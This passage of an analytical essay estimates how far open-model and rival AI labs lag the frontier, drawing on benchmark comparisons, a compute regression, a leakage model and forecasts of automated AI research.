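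Whether a lab should withhold findings from its own researchers depends on how much would otherwise leak. A lab could reasonably restrict one unusually valuable method to the few people who need to understand it. Withholding everyday results, such as which settings failed, would be much harder to justify because so many of its researchers would otherwise use them.

### How far ahead can the internal model be?

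Patel thinks a leading lab might keep its best internal model six months ahead of the one it sells. Epoch AI also says leading labs might reserve their most powerful models for themselves or selected customers, which would make distillation harder.

At present, a six-month gap between the best internal model and the best public one may not speed up the leader's research very much. If the internal model made research 30% faster and the public model made it 20% faster, the leader would work 8% faster than a rival using the public model. Patel argues that the same six months would matter more if progress accelerated, because the two models would then be further apart.

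Competition makes it hard for a lab to hold a model back for long. OpenAI's models served only a small part of Cursor's traffic, and OpenAI had said publicly that it didn't trust Cursor's owner. Yet within about three months of announcing the cutoff, it agreed to supply Astra. OpenAI credited technical progress by the two companies in its announcement, so commercial pressure may not be the only explanation. A leading lab that delays a release also misses out on the kind of feedback Meta is trying to get from its engineers.

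How long a leader can hold back a model depends largely on how close the next lab is. Suppose a rival is three months behind and releases its models as soon as they are ready. If the leader holds each model back for six months, the rival will have the better public model for the last three months, and customers can leave. The leader would lose few customers by waiting only three months. It could wait longer if its closest competitors did too, for instance because they all had to follow the same safety rules. Patel expects such rules to slow the American labs more than the Chinese labs that release open models, so a long delay at every American lab would mainly help the Chinese labs catch up with the American models available to the public.

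## How far behind are the rivals, and what explains the gap?

Most measurements of how far followers lag compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's service. Chinese labs have made most of the best open models since mid-2024, so the comparison roughly separates labs with little compute from labs with a lot. That separation may be becoming less accurate. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so measurements that count only open models will make Alibaba look further behind than it is.

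### Three months or ten

The most general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models were an average of three months, or about 7 points, behind the best closed models. For January to May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

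The lag in months and the gap in points don't match very well. Epoch AI estimates that the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. One possible reason is that a lag in months only counts levels that open models have already reached, while the gap in points includes the progress the leaders have made since. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, from Artificial Analysis, and found that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. That matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already had 60.

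The choice of benchmarks matters more. DeepSeek said its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put V4 about eight months behind. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of which it considered safe from leaking into training data.

*How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already passed. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them the following January, a lag of 4.3 months. Recent lags were about four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten on those with private ones. On both sets of benchmarks, the lag was smallest around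 the release of R1 and has grown since.

The obvious explanation is that developers of open models have trained on public benchmark questions, or very similar ones, but some of the difference may come from the testing. To keep the questions private, testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one "private" benchmark, which could make closed models look further ahead.

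In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged closed models by four to seven months on hacking skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests.

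Later results are less favourable to the followers. CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in joint British and American tests but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI put the best open model six to seven months behind on its cyber index. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, has no general figure newer than May's, but it includes a lag of about seven months in reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

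| What was compared | Measured by | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open models on a general index, to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| The same, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks | CAISI | about 8 months |
| Open models on public benchmarks, 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 4–6 months |
| Open models on private benchmarks, 2026 | *How far behind are open models* | 8–10 months |
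| Two Chinese models on hacking tasks, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Best open model on hacking tasks, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

### Seven weeks at the top

The labs with the most compute are much closer to one another. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and mid-2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a model held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest lead after GPT-4's was o1's, at just over three months.

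These changes are between models, so the old and new leaders can come from the same lab. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch AI's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the lead has passed from one lab to another. The turnover continued in November 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 replaced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

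Some of the lead changes are probably noise. The frontier normally rises about 2 points on Epoch AI's index in seven weeks, while the uncertainty interval for a single model such as GPT-5.5 spans about 10 points. Also, if several equally good labs took turns releasing models, the lead would change with almost every release. The number of lead changes shows that the top labs are close together, as we would expect when their compute differs by less than a factor of three, but it doesn't tell us what would happen if one lab had ten times as much compute as the next.

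### Looking for secret methods in 809 models

Rival labs might stay close because they all know the same methods, or because methods matter little compared with the amount of training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their measure of ability was MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted

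ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(c) + period + developer + residual

where y is a model's score after correcting for lucky guesses and c is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which, unlike the score, has no upper limit. "Period" captures progress that all developers share, and "developer" captures a lasting advantage of one company, the "secret sauce". The residual is whatever is peculiar to a single model.

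Multiplying compute by ten raises the log-odds by b, which was estimated at 0.79. An effect of size d on the log-odds is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(d/b). Shared progress between the first and last periods came to 0.69, equivalent to 7.5 times the compute. Compared with small developers, the developer effects ranged from the equivalent of 2.3 times the compute for DeepSeek to about 61 times for Microsoft and Nvidia.

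Mertens and his co-authors estimated how much each factor contributed to the differences in models' scores. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, the developer 14%, and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute explained 45%.

The headline figure of 80% to 90% for the share of frontier performance explained by compute comes from a separate calculation on two models. The best model at the start of the period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Compute accounted for 77% of the first score and 88% of the second. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Greater compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards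 subtracted 1.3.

This result is less certain than it looks because OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. The study relies on an outside website's estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations, which is eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a later model known for its heavy use of compute. If the true figure were a tenth as large, compute would have contributed 2.1 instead of 2.9. But when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from such estimates, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier.

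A bigger problem is in the appendix, where b falls to 0.47 when the regression includes only the larger models of the major developers. With that value, compute contributes about 1.7 of the 2.5, and shared progress is worth a factor of about 50 instead of 7.5. The sample is small (61 models) and the errors are large, but these are the models most relevant to the frontier. Compute was probably the main reason top models improved in these years, though a share of 80% to 90% seems too precise.

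### What the regression can't separate

A large lab usually improves its methods while it adds compute. Suppose ten times the compute raises the log-odds by only 0.5, but labs that scale up tenfold also tend to discover private methods worth another 0.3. The regression's estimate for compute would then be 0.8. The developer effect is a single number for each company over the whole period, so it doesn't account for methods that a company had in 2025 but not in 2023. Methods that work better at larger scale also make the effects of compute and methods hard to separate.

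Leaks distort the estimates in the other direction. A secret that reaches every lab within a few months looks like shared progress, even if one lab paid for all the experiments. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers will look unusually efficient, because c includes only the training of its own model. This may partly explain why the highest developer effects belong to companies with many small models.

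The study also provides very little evidence about the leading labs' secrets. OpenAI's developer effect is 0.81, equivalent to about ten times the compute, but its standard error is 0.69. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain. The data are therefore compatible with either a large secret advantage at these labs or none. The study does establish that some developers make small models much more efficiently than others.

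Models from the same company also vary widely in efficiency. After allowing for the developer and the period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th. On a mathematics benchmark the factor is 186. Some of this must be error in the compute figures, and some comes from fine-tuning models for different purposes. But a company's models wouldn't differ this much if it used one fixed set of methods for all of them. A rival that hires someone from a leading lab therefore can't be sure of getting the methods behind that lab's best models.

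The data exclude reasoning models such as o1, because nobody outside the labs knows how much compute they use while answering. This omission is important, since o1 and its successors have produced much of the progress since 2024. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale.

### Old capabilities spread while new ones appear

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects that occur if better methods reach everyone. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so a lab with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could do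 far more than reach 93%.

The same improvement lets followers reach last year's capabilities and lets leaders with bigger budgets reach new ones. A fall in the compute needed for old capabilities is therefore equally compatible with a permanent lead, though people often take it as evidence that the leaders are losing their advantage. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers (about 8,000-fold if small ones are included) in the same years that the top score rose from 30% to 85%.

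According to Pilz and colleagues, the gap would widen if leaders increased their spending faster than followers or kept some improvements to themselves. It would narrow if there were a ceiling on useful performance. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute gives almost no advantage there. But a small lead might be worth a great deal where models compete directly, as in trading.

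### Will the meek inherit?

An MIT working paper by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argues that something like a ceiling applies to language models in general. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the paper, describes a comparison of a leading developer that multiplies its training spending by 3.6 every year and a "meek" one that spends $1,000 every time. The leader's advantage in prediction error grows at first and later shrinks, even though the ratio of their budgets keeps growing.

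No model can get below a certain prediction error, so the leader's advantage can't exceed the difference between a low-budget developer's error and that minimum. That difference keeps shrinking because better chips and algorithms improve even a $1,000 model.

It falls slowly, however. The brief assumes that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute every eight months and that chips double in power every two years, so the effective compute that $1,000 buys quadruples each year. With the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for small Transformers, the meek model would take more than five years to halve its distance from the floor. A larger exponent would shorten that time.

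The argument also requires that both developers train on the same kind of data and that the advantage lie in predicting that data. The MIT researchers are unsure whether it holds for models that learn from synthetic data or choose their own training data, since those models could acquire skills that no human text contains. Reinforcement learning, which takes up a growing part of frontier training, may well be such a case. The researchers did find diminishing returns to the compute a model uses while answering.

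A small difference in error rate can also become a large difference in usefulness. If one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 98%, they will seem nearly identical on short questions, but on a task with 100 steps, the first will succeed 37% of the time and the second 13%. GLM-5.2's longer lag on the 32-step network attack fits this pattern, though AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

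Thompson co-wrote both MIT papers, and the papers' conclusions are compatible. Compute could explain most of the improvement at the frontier up to 2025 and still bring smaller advantages later. But meek models converging on a floor can't explain a lag of three to ten months in 2026, because these followers spend far more than $1,000 and the frontier was still rising by 14 points a year.

### Why the lag is short

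Epoch AI's preferred explanation is that the lag has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has too. Its figures for training compute give this some support. R1 used about a tenth of o1's compute, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released a year later, used about an eleventh of GPT-5's. But the estimates for the OpenAI models are speculative, and other pairs of models have different ratios. Grok 4 used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which slightly outscored it half a year later. In its April essay, Epoch AI called its explanation a weak guess, partly because it lacked data on the labs' total compute over time.

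A constant compute gap could keep the lag steady, but the length of the lag also depends on methods. At recent rates of progress, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be roughly 11 months behind. The actual lag is no greater than that, even on private benchmarks, where it is eight to ten months. So either the followers' methods are about as good as the leaders', or distillation and other shortcuts are making up the difference.

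Leakage would explain how the followers' methods got so good. It also fits the small lag in early 2025, when R1 came out four months after o1-preview and several labs were adopting the same new idea. And it might explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind at exploiting software flaws. The Decoder suggests distillation as a reason, which would make sense if Moonshot could copy the ordinary skills of American models but had little access to the hacking skills that American labs restrict.

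Diminishing returns to research compute would also limit the lead, even without leaks, because the leader's extra experiments would gain it relatively little. But diminishing returns alone wouldn't make the follower's methods equal to the leader's.

Benchmarks that understate the followers' lag distort its size more than its trend. In the LessWrong figures, the lag is almost twice as long on private questions as on public ones, but it rises and falls in much the same way on both. If followers had been hiding a rapidly growing gap by training on public questions, the difference between the two measurements should have grown.

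Withheld models are harder to rule out. The measured lag covers only models that outsiders can test, so if a leader's best internal model is six months ahead of its best public one, a measured lag of four months means a real lag of ten. In November 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations, and OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. If leaders hold back more of their best work each year, the measured lag could stay the same while the real one grows. Followers can hold models back too, but they have less reason to, because many of them attract users through open releases.

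### Which observations would help

The compute gap between American and Chinese labs is now changing, which offers a way to test how much the Chinese labs' lag depends on compute. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors in 2026 that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. If the ratio of American to Chinese labs' compute rises from about 10 to the 25 or 50 that Dylan Patel's figures imply, a lag that depends on compute should lengthen noticeably in 2027. If the lag on private benchmarks stays the same despite that rise, leakage must be helping Chinese labs keep up more than Epoch AI thinks. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad would complicate the comparison, since nobody counts them reliably. White House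 officials believe that Moonshot trained Kimi on such chips.

Researchers could separate leakage from diminishing returns by looking at the methods that followers use. A follower that learns from leaks should adopt the leader's methods in roughly the same order, after a delay. A follower that keeps up because the leader gains little from extra compute should often find different methods that work equally well. DeepSeek's attention method is one such alternative, while the reasoning models that followed o1 look more like delayed adoption of the leader's methods.

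Better data on the leaders would also help. OpenAI recently published how the perplexity of its pre-trained models has improved over time and asked other labs to do the same, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. If several labs reported it for the same unpublished text, along with each model's training compute and the date it finished training, outsiders could compare the labs' methods at equal compute without relying on benchmarks that a developer can train for. The dates would also show how long each lab had kept a model to itself. Perplexity wouldn't capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, so comparing that would still require previously unseen tests.

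## How large a lead could compute buy, and would automated research change it?

A follower discovers new methods more slowly than the leader, but it also learns some of the leader's. A small model can illustrate how far behind these two effects leave the follower. The model uses rough inputs and is not a forecast, but it is useful mostly for showing which assumptions matter.

### A model of two labs

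Suppose the leader's algorithms improve at a steady rate g on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal percentage gains. If their efficiency triples every year, g is ln 3, or about 1.1. The follower has R times less research compute, so without leaks it would improve at g × R^(−β), where β is the compute exponent. If G is the gap between the labs on the log scale, the follower also gains δ × G a year from leaks, where δ is the leakage rate. The gap then changes at the rate

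dG/dt = g × (1 − R^(−β)) − δ × G

The first term is what the leader gains each year by researching faster, and the second is what the follower recovers through leaks. A wider gap leaks faster because the follower has more to learn, so G stops growing once the two terms are equal. Dividing that gap by g gives the follower's lag in methods, in years:

lag = (1 − R^(−β)) / δ

If β is 0.43, as one forecaster's guess implies, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute does its own research at 37% of the leader's speed. If half of any gap also leaks within six months, δ is 1.39 a year and the follower's lag settles at about 5.4 months. If the labs started level, the lag would reach three-quarters of that after a year.

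Further compute adds little to the lead. A leader with 25 times the follower's compute is 6.5 months ahead, and one with 100 times is 7.5 months ahead. In this model, the lead cannot exceed 1/δ, or 8.7 months, which is the average time an insight takes to leak. Even a follower that did no research would be only that far behind.

The leakage rate matters more, and nobody has measured it for AI labs. Halving the rate would double every lag. The firms Mansfield studied in the 1980s learned how a rival's new product worked within about a year. If insights took a year on average to leak, the lag would be 7.5 months and the maximum lag would be 12 months.

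### What the model leaves out

The 5.4-month lag is in methods only, and compute also lets the leader train larger models. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year while algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold larger training run equals 11 months of progress. The lag in methods adds only 2.4 months to that, because better methods account for less than half of each year's growth.

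The total of about 13 months is longer than the measured lags of three to ten months. The difference could come from distillation, which is not included in the model, or from insights leaking faster than the modeled rate. Leaders may also put less of their extra compute into the final training run.

Some methods work only with more compute than the follower has. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute needs about 20 months to reach the leader's present scale. If a quarter of the leader's progress came from methods that need that scale, the follower's average lag in methods would rise from 5.4 to about nine months. The 8.7-month maximum would no longer hold, because the wait gets longer as the compute ratio R grows.

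The leader may also learn from the follower. If their discoveries never overlap and leak equally fast in both directions, the gap in methods stays the same size but both labs improve faster, so the lag falls to about four months. If the leader instead learns of the follower's discoveries immediately, the lag is 6.3 months.

Under the formula, the gap grows forever if nothing leaks. This underestimates the follower, because its compute keeps growing and the ideas it has yet to find are easier than the ones the leader is working on. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a scenario in which a lab that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because its total compute has quadrupled by then. By the same arithmetic, a follower that always had a tenth of the leader's research compute could stay about 20 months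 behind even without leakage.

### When compute supplies the researchers

If AI systems do the research, compute supplies researchers as well as experiments. The forecaster whose guess gives a β of 0.43 also estimated that, in this case, a lab with a fifth of the compute would progress 3.5 times as slowly. That implies a β of ln 3.5 / ln 5, or 0.78.

The estimate starts with an exponent of 0.5 for experiments and another 0.5 for the speed of researchers. Extra compute lets a lab run more AI researchers but doesn't make each one think faster. The forecaster assumed that having 100 times as many researchers helps only as much as making them 10 times as fast, a square-root relationship that halves the second exponent to 0.25. The exponents then add up to 0.75, so a lab with a fifth of the compute would be 3.3 times as slow. The forecaster raised this to 3.5, partly because experiments might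 matter more once AI did all the thinking.

The formula β = λ × s gives a similar answer. If compute supplies every input, 1% more compute means 1% more research effort, so s is 1 and β equals the parallelisation penalty λ. A shortage of people no longer limits how a lab uses extra chips, but the lab still loses some efficiency by doing more work in parallel. If there is also a limit to how much research can be done in parallel, as Trammell suggests, the advantage is smaller still.

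*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* both use a lower exponent, 0.5, in scenarios that begin when AI has automated machine-learning engineering. With that value, a tenfold compute advantage gives a lag of 5.9 months. The exponent is an assumption of the scenarios rather than a measurement, so it is no better supported than the forecaster's estimate.

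The table gives the lag in months.

| Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | People do the research (β = 0.43) | AI does the research (β = 0.78) | AI does the research and leakage halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| 25 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 16.5 |
| Unlimited | 8.7 | 8.7 | 17.3 |

Automation by itself adds less than two months to the lag at any of these ratios. The largest proportional increase, about half, is in the first row, where the largest American labs are.

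Much of the benefit of extra AI labour may arrive only when automation is nearly complete. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research consists of many tasks that all have to be done, and AI can do a share α of them. Suppose the people at each lab supply one unit of labour and AI supplies X units, and the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.5. The paper's formula for research capacity becomes

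1 / (α²/X + (1 − α)²)

as long as each AI task gets at least as much labour as each human one. If the follower's chips supply ten units of AI labour and the leader's supply a hundred, their capacities are:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Follower | Leader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 9.2 |

When people still have to do half of the tasks, ten times the AI labour hardly helps. When 99% of tasks are automated, the follower has too little AI labour to do them all, so its people have to help, and its capacity is just the sum of its human and AI labour. The leader has enough AI labour to benefit when the last of these tasks are automated. The paper leaves out compute for experiments. Including it would give the leader some advantage in the first row as well.

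### Would fewer secrets leak?

The last column of the larger table assumes that automation halves leakage. It might do so partly because automated researchers don't resign. Trammell expects they would not be tempted to leave a lab to start a competitor, and notes that some growth models suggest this would greatly help technological development. A lab could also run its research with fewer people who understood the methods, so fewer could explain them to a new employer.

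The researchers who remained might understand less of the work. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) expect automated research to produce fewer results that people can read and to leave less time for reviewing them. A researcher who has only approved a method that AI designed takes less knowledge to a rival than one who spent a year developing it. They add that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if research automation becomes important to its competitive position, which would also leave rivals with less to distil.

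But the leader still has to sell products, which give rivals clues and answers to train on. Theft could also become more damaging. Someone who copied an automated researcher's weights, code and experiment logs would have the equivalent of the lab's research staff and their notes, whereas an employee who changes jobs takes only what one person knows. The thief would still need chips to run the copies, so a follower with little compute would gain less from the theft than another large lab.

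Automated researchers could also help a follower reproduce methods it hears about. A rumour that a method works is more useful to a lab that can write and test ten versions of it overnight. Rival labs may also make the same discoveries independently more often, which would look like a leak to an outside observer. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and similar models, or models distilled from one another, may suggest the same experiments to rival labs.

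Suppose half of all leakage now passes through people and half through products, theft and reproduction. If automation ended the leakage through people and changed nothing else, δ would halve and the lag at a tenfold compute ratio would be 14.4 months. If it also doubled the leakage through the other channels, the lag would return to 7.2 months. Nobody knows the present shares, so it is uncertain whether automation would lengthen or shorten the lag overall.

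### The same lag, a wider gap

The rate of progress, g, doesn't appear in the formula for the lag, because a faster leader discovers more but also has more to leak. A higher g does widen the gap in capability, though. If automation makes research ten times as fast while leakage stays the same, a lag of 7.2 months equals six years of progress at the old pace. If efficiency used to triple each year, the leader's algorithms would be more than 700 times as efficient as the follower's, provided that so much improvement is still possible.

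Some of the formal scenarios assume a tenfold speed-up in research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, research with the same compute is ten times as fast once AI surpasses the best human experts in every scientific field as it was when AI automated machine-learning engineering. Compute doubles every six months between those two points.

The follower's lag in months could shrink even as the gap in progress widened. Suppose the pace of progress doubles every six months and the follower does no research of its own. With the same leakage rate as before, the follower would be six months behind instead of 8.7, but the leader would achieve more and more in those six months. Most comparisons of labs measure the lag in months, so they could make the gap appear to shrink while it is growing.

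AI may also speed up leakage by helping followers absorb discoveries faster. If they did so ten times as fast, matching the speedup in the leader's research, the 7.2-month lag would shrink to about three weeks and the capability gap would stay the same as it is now. If they sped up by less than the leader, the gap would grow.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has a more detailed version of the two-lab model. The follower starts six months behind and advances through diffusion and its own research, which gets faster as its models improve. In that scenario, diffusion determines how long the follower takes to catch up, while the leader keeps its lead by moving fast. The starting lag and the other differences between the two labs are assumptions.

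### Would progress keep accelerating?

Whether g rises once or keeps rising depends on the strength of the feedback loop between models and algorithms. To determine when this loop would sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research, the response of research effort to better models, and the response of models to better algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or compute.

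They estimate the return to research at about 1, so once efficiency has tripled, a lab needs three times the research effort to keep up the same pace. They also estimate that tripling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 7 points. To sustain the pace, each point gained must therefore raise research effort by roughly 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI gave researchers little help then and now makes them four times as productive, the figure Anthropic's staff have reported, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop of AI speeding up AI research doesn't yet sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger.

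The conclusion depends on which estimates are used. The fastest estimate of efficiency growth implies a return to research of 2.1, which lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. But the 9% is probably too high, because they consider the fourfold figure an overestimate and it describes only people's work, which is one part of the research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6 times, or about 3% per point.

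They also point out that better algorithms may need more compute before they improve anything. In an extreme example in their appendix, capability is

min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, further discoveries have no effect until the lab gets more chips. In such a world, a leak of the leader's best algorithms would be of no immediate use to a follower whose T was already the smaller number. The leader would also stop benefiting from its own discoveries once it ran short of compute.

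According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an intelligence explosion with fixed compute and staff requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and the cost of AI labour to fall quickly enough. For the first requirement, the paper uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still required people. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above the required 1, though its 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. For the second requirement, the return on efficiency is barely above 1.

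Both requirements held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. According to the paper, this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. AI labour in this model is compute multiplied by efficiency, so a lab with ten times the chips has as much AI labour as a rival whose models need a tenth as much compute to run. The leader's compute therefore provides the input that is likely to be scarce, although a fixed stock of chips can't sustain the acceleration.

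The paper omits experimental compute and never lets automation reach 100%. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include more of the economy. In their model, several research sectors make one another more productive, and growing output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. Because the feedback runs through the whole economy, the result doesn't show whether a single company could keep the benefits.

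Forecasters were less confident of a quick acceleration. In a METR survey in August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Toner and her co-authors found that the workshop participants disagreed largely because they pictured automation differently. Some expected AI to take over more and more of the research. Others thought that a few tasks would stay hard to automate, or that progress would keep creating new work for people. Toner and her co-authors doubt that early evidence will settle the matter, since optimists can treat new bottlenecks as temporary and sceptics can regard any successes as easy cases.

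The disagreement also affects the leader's advantage. If people remain essential to research, the compute exponent β should stay closer to 0.43 than to 0.78, and a lab couldn't make up for a shortage of good researchers by buying chips.

### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, argue for a large acceleration by first imagining a handicapped lab. They compare three companies with the same total compute, 10 million H100 chips for a year, but different amounts of time and labour:

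| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a frontier lab | Similar to today's frontier labs | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything achieved by SlowCorp, which has fewer, slower and less able researchers. They argue that if a lab loses that much from a weaker workforce, it should gain a similar amount from having more, faster and better researchers. AutomatedCorp's AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects a small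 gain has to explain why extra labour should stop helping at about the level labs happen to have now.

One commenter answered that today's labs have adapted to their mix of people and chips. A company suddenly given 625,000 H100s per researcher would struggle, but a company that had always worked that way would have developed different methods, such as training runs that finish in a day and automated searches for good settings. That company would still be slower than a normal lab, but nobody can say by how much, which makes the comparison much less persuasive.

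Another objection is that SlowCorp is held back by physical delays as well as a shortage of labour. It can't complete a long training run in a week, however many chips it has. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore this by imagining chips that run 50 times as fast, but the commenter found this hard and suspected that such delays accounted for most of the original intuition.

A third commenter doubted that 1,000 AI research groups would be much better than a few. The groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times, and somebody would have to manage them, so the commenter expected a speed-up closer to 10x than 20x. The reply was that the AI researchers would also be faster and more capable. Even with a harsh penalty exponent of 0.4, 50 times as many workers would be worth about a fivefold increase in speed.

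The thought experiment is about the pace of progress with total compute held constant, but it can be extended to two labs with different amounts of compute. A follower with a tenth of AutomatedCorp's compute could run 20,000 AI researchers instead of 200,000. If its model were as good, each researcher would be as fast and capable as the leader's. With the exponent of 0.4, the leader's tenfold advantage in numbers would then make its research only 2.5 times as fast, before counting any gain from running more experiments. A follower without a comparable model would be much further behind, because its researchers would lack the speed and quality that account for most of the estimated speedup.

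### What the labs report

Cunningham and colleagues have collected the figures that labs have begun to publish on how much AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity for the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-assessments, and Cunningham and colleagues find the multiples hard to interpret, though they see a clear upward trend.

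Anthropic also says that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure counts lines, and AI systems can write more lines than a job needs. A more relevant test compares the choices that models and human researchers make about what to do next in a research project. Mythos Preview's choices beat the humans' 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Anthropic ran this test on its own model too.

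Anthropic has divided its model research and development into 378 types of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* couldn't use this data to estimate its capability return, because Anthropic has published only the totals, not the list of tasks or the individual ratings.

None of these figures compares a leader with a follower, and rivals that use the same public model get the same help. To measure the leader's advantage, outsiders would need to know how much faster its researchers work with its internal model than with the best public one.

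### A lead that compounds through the economy

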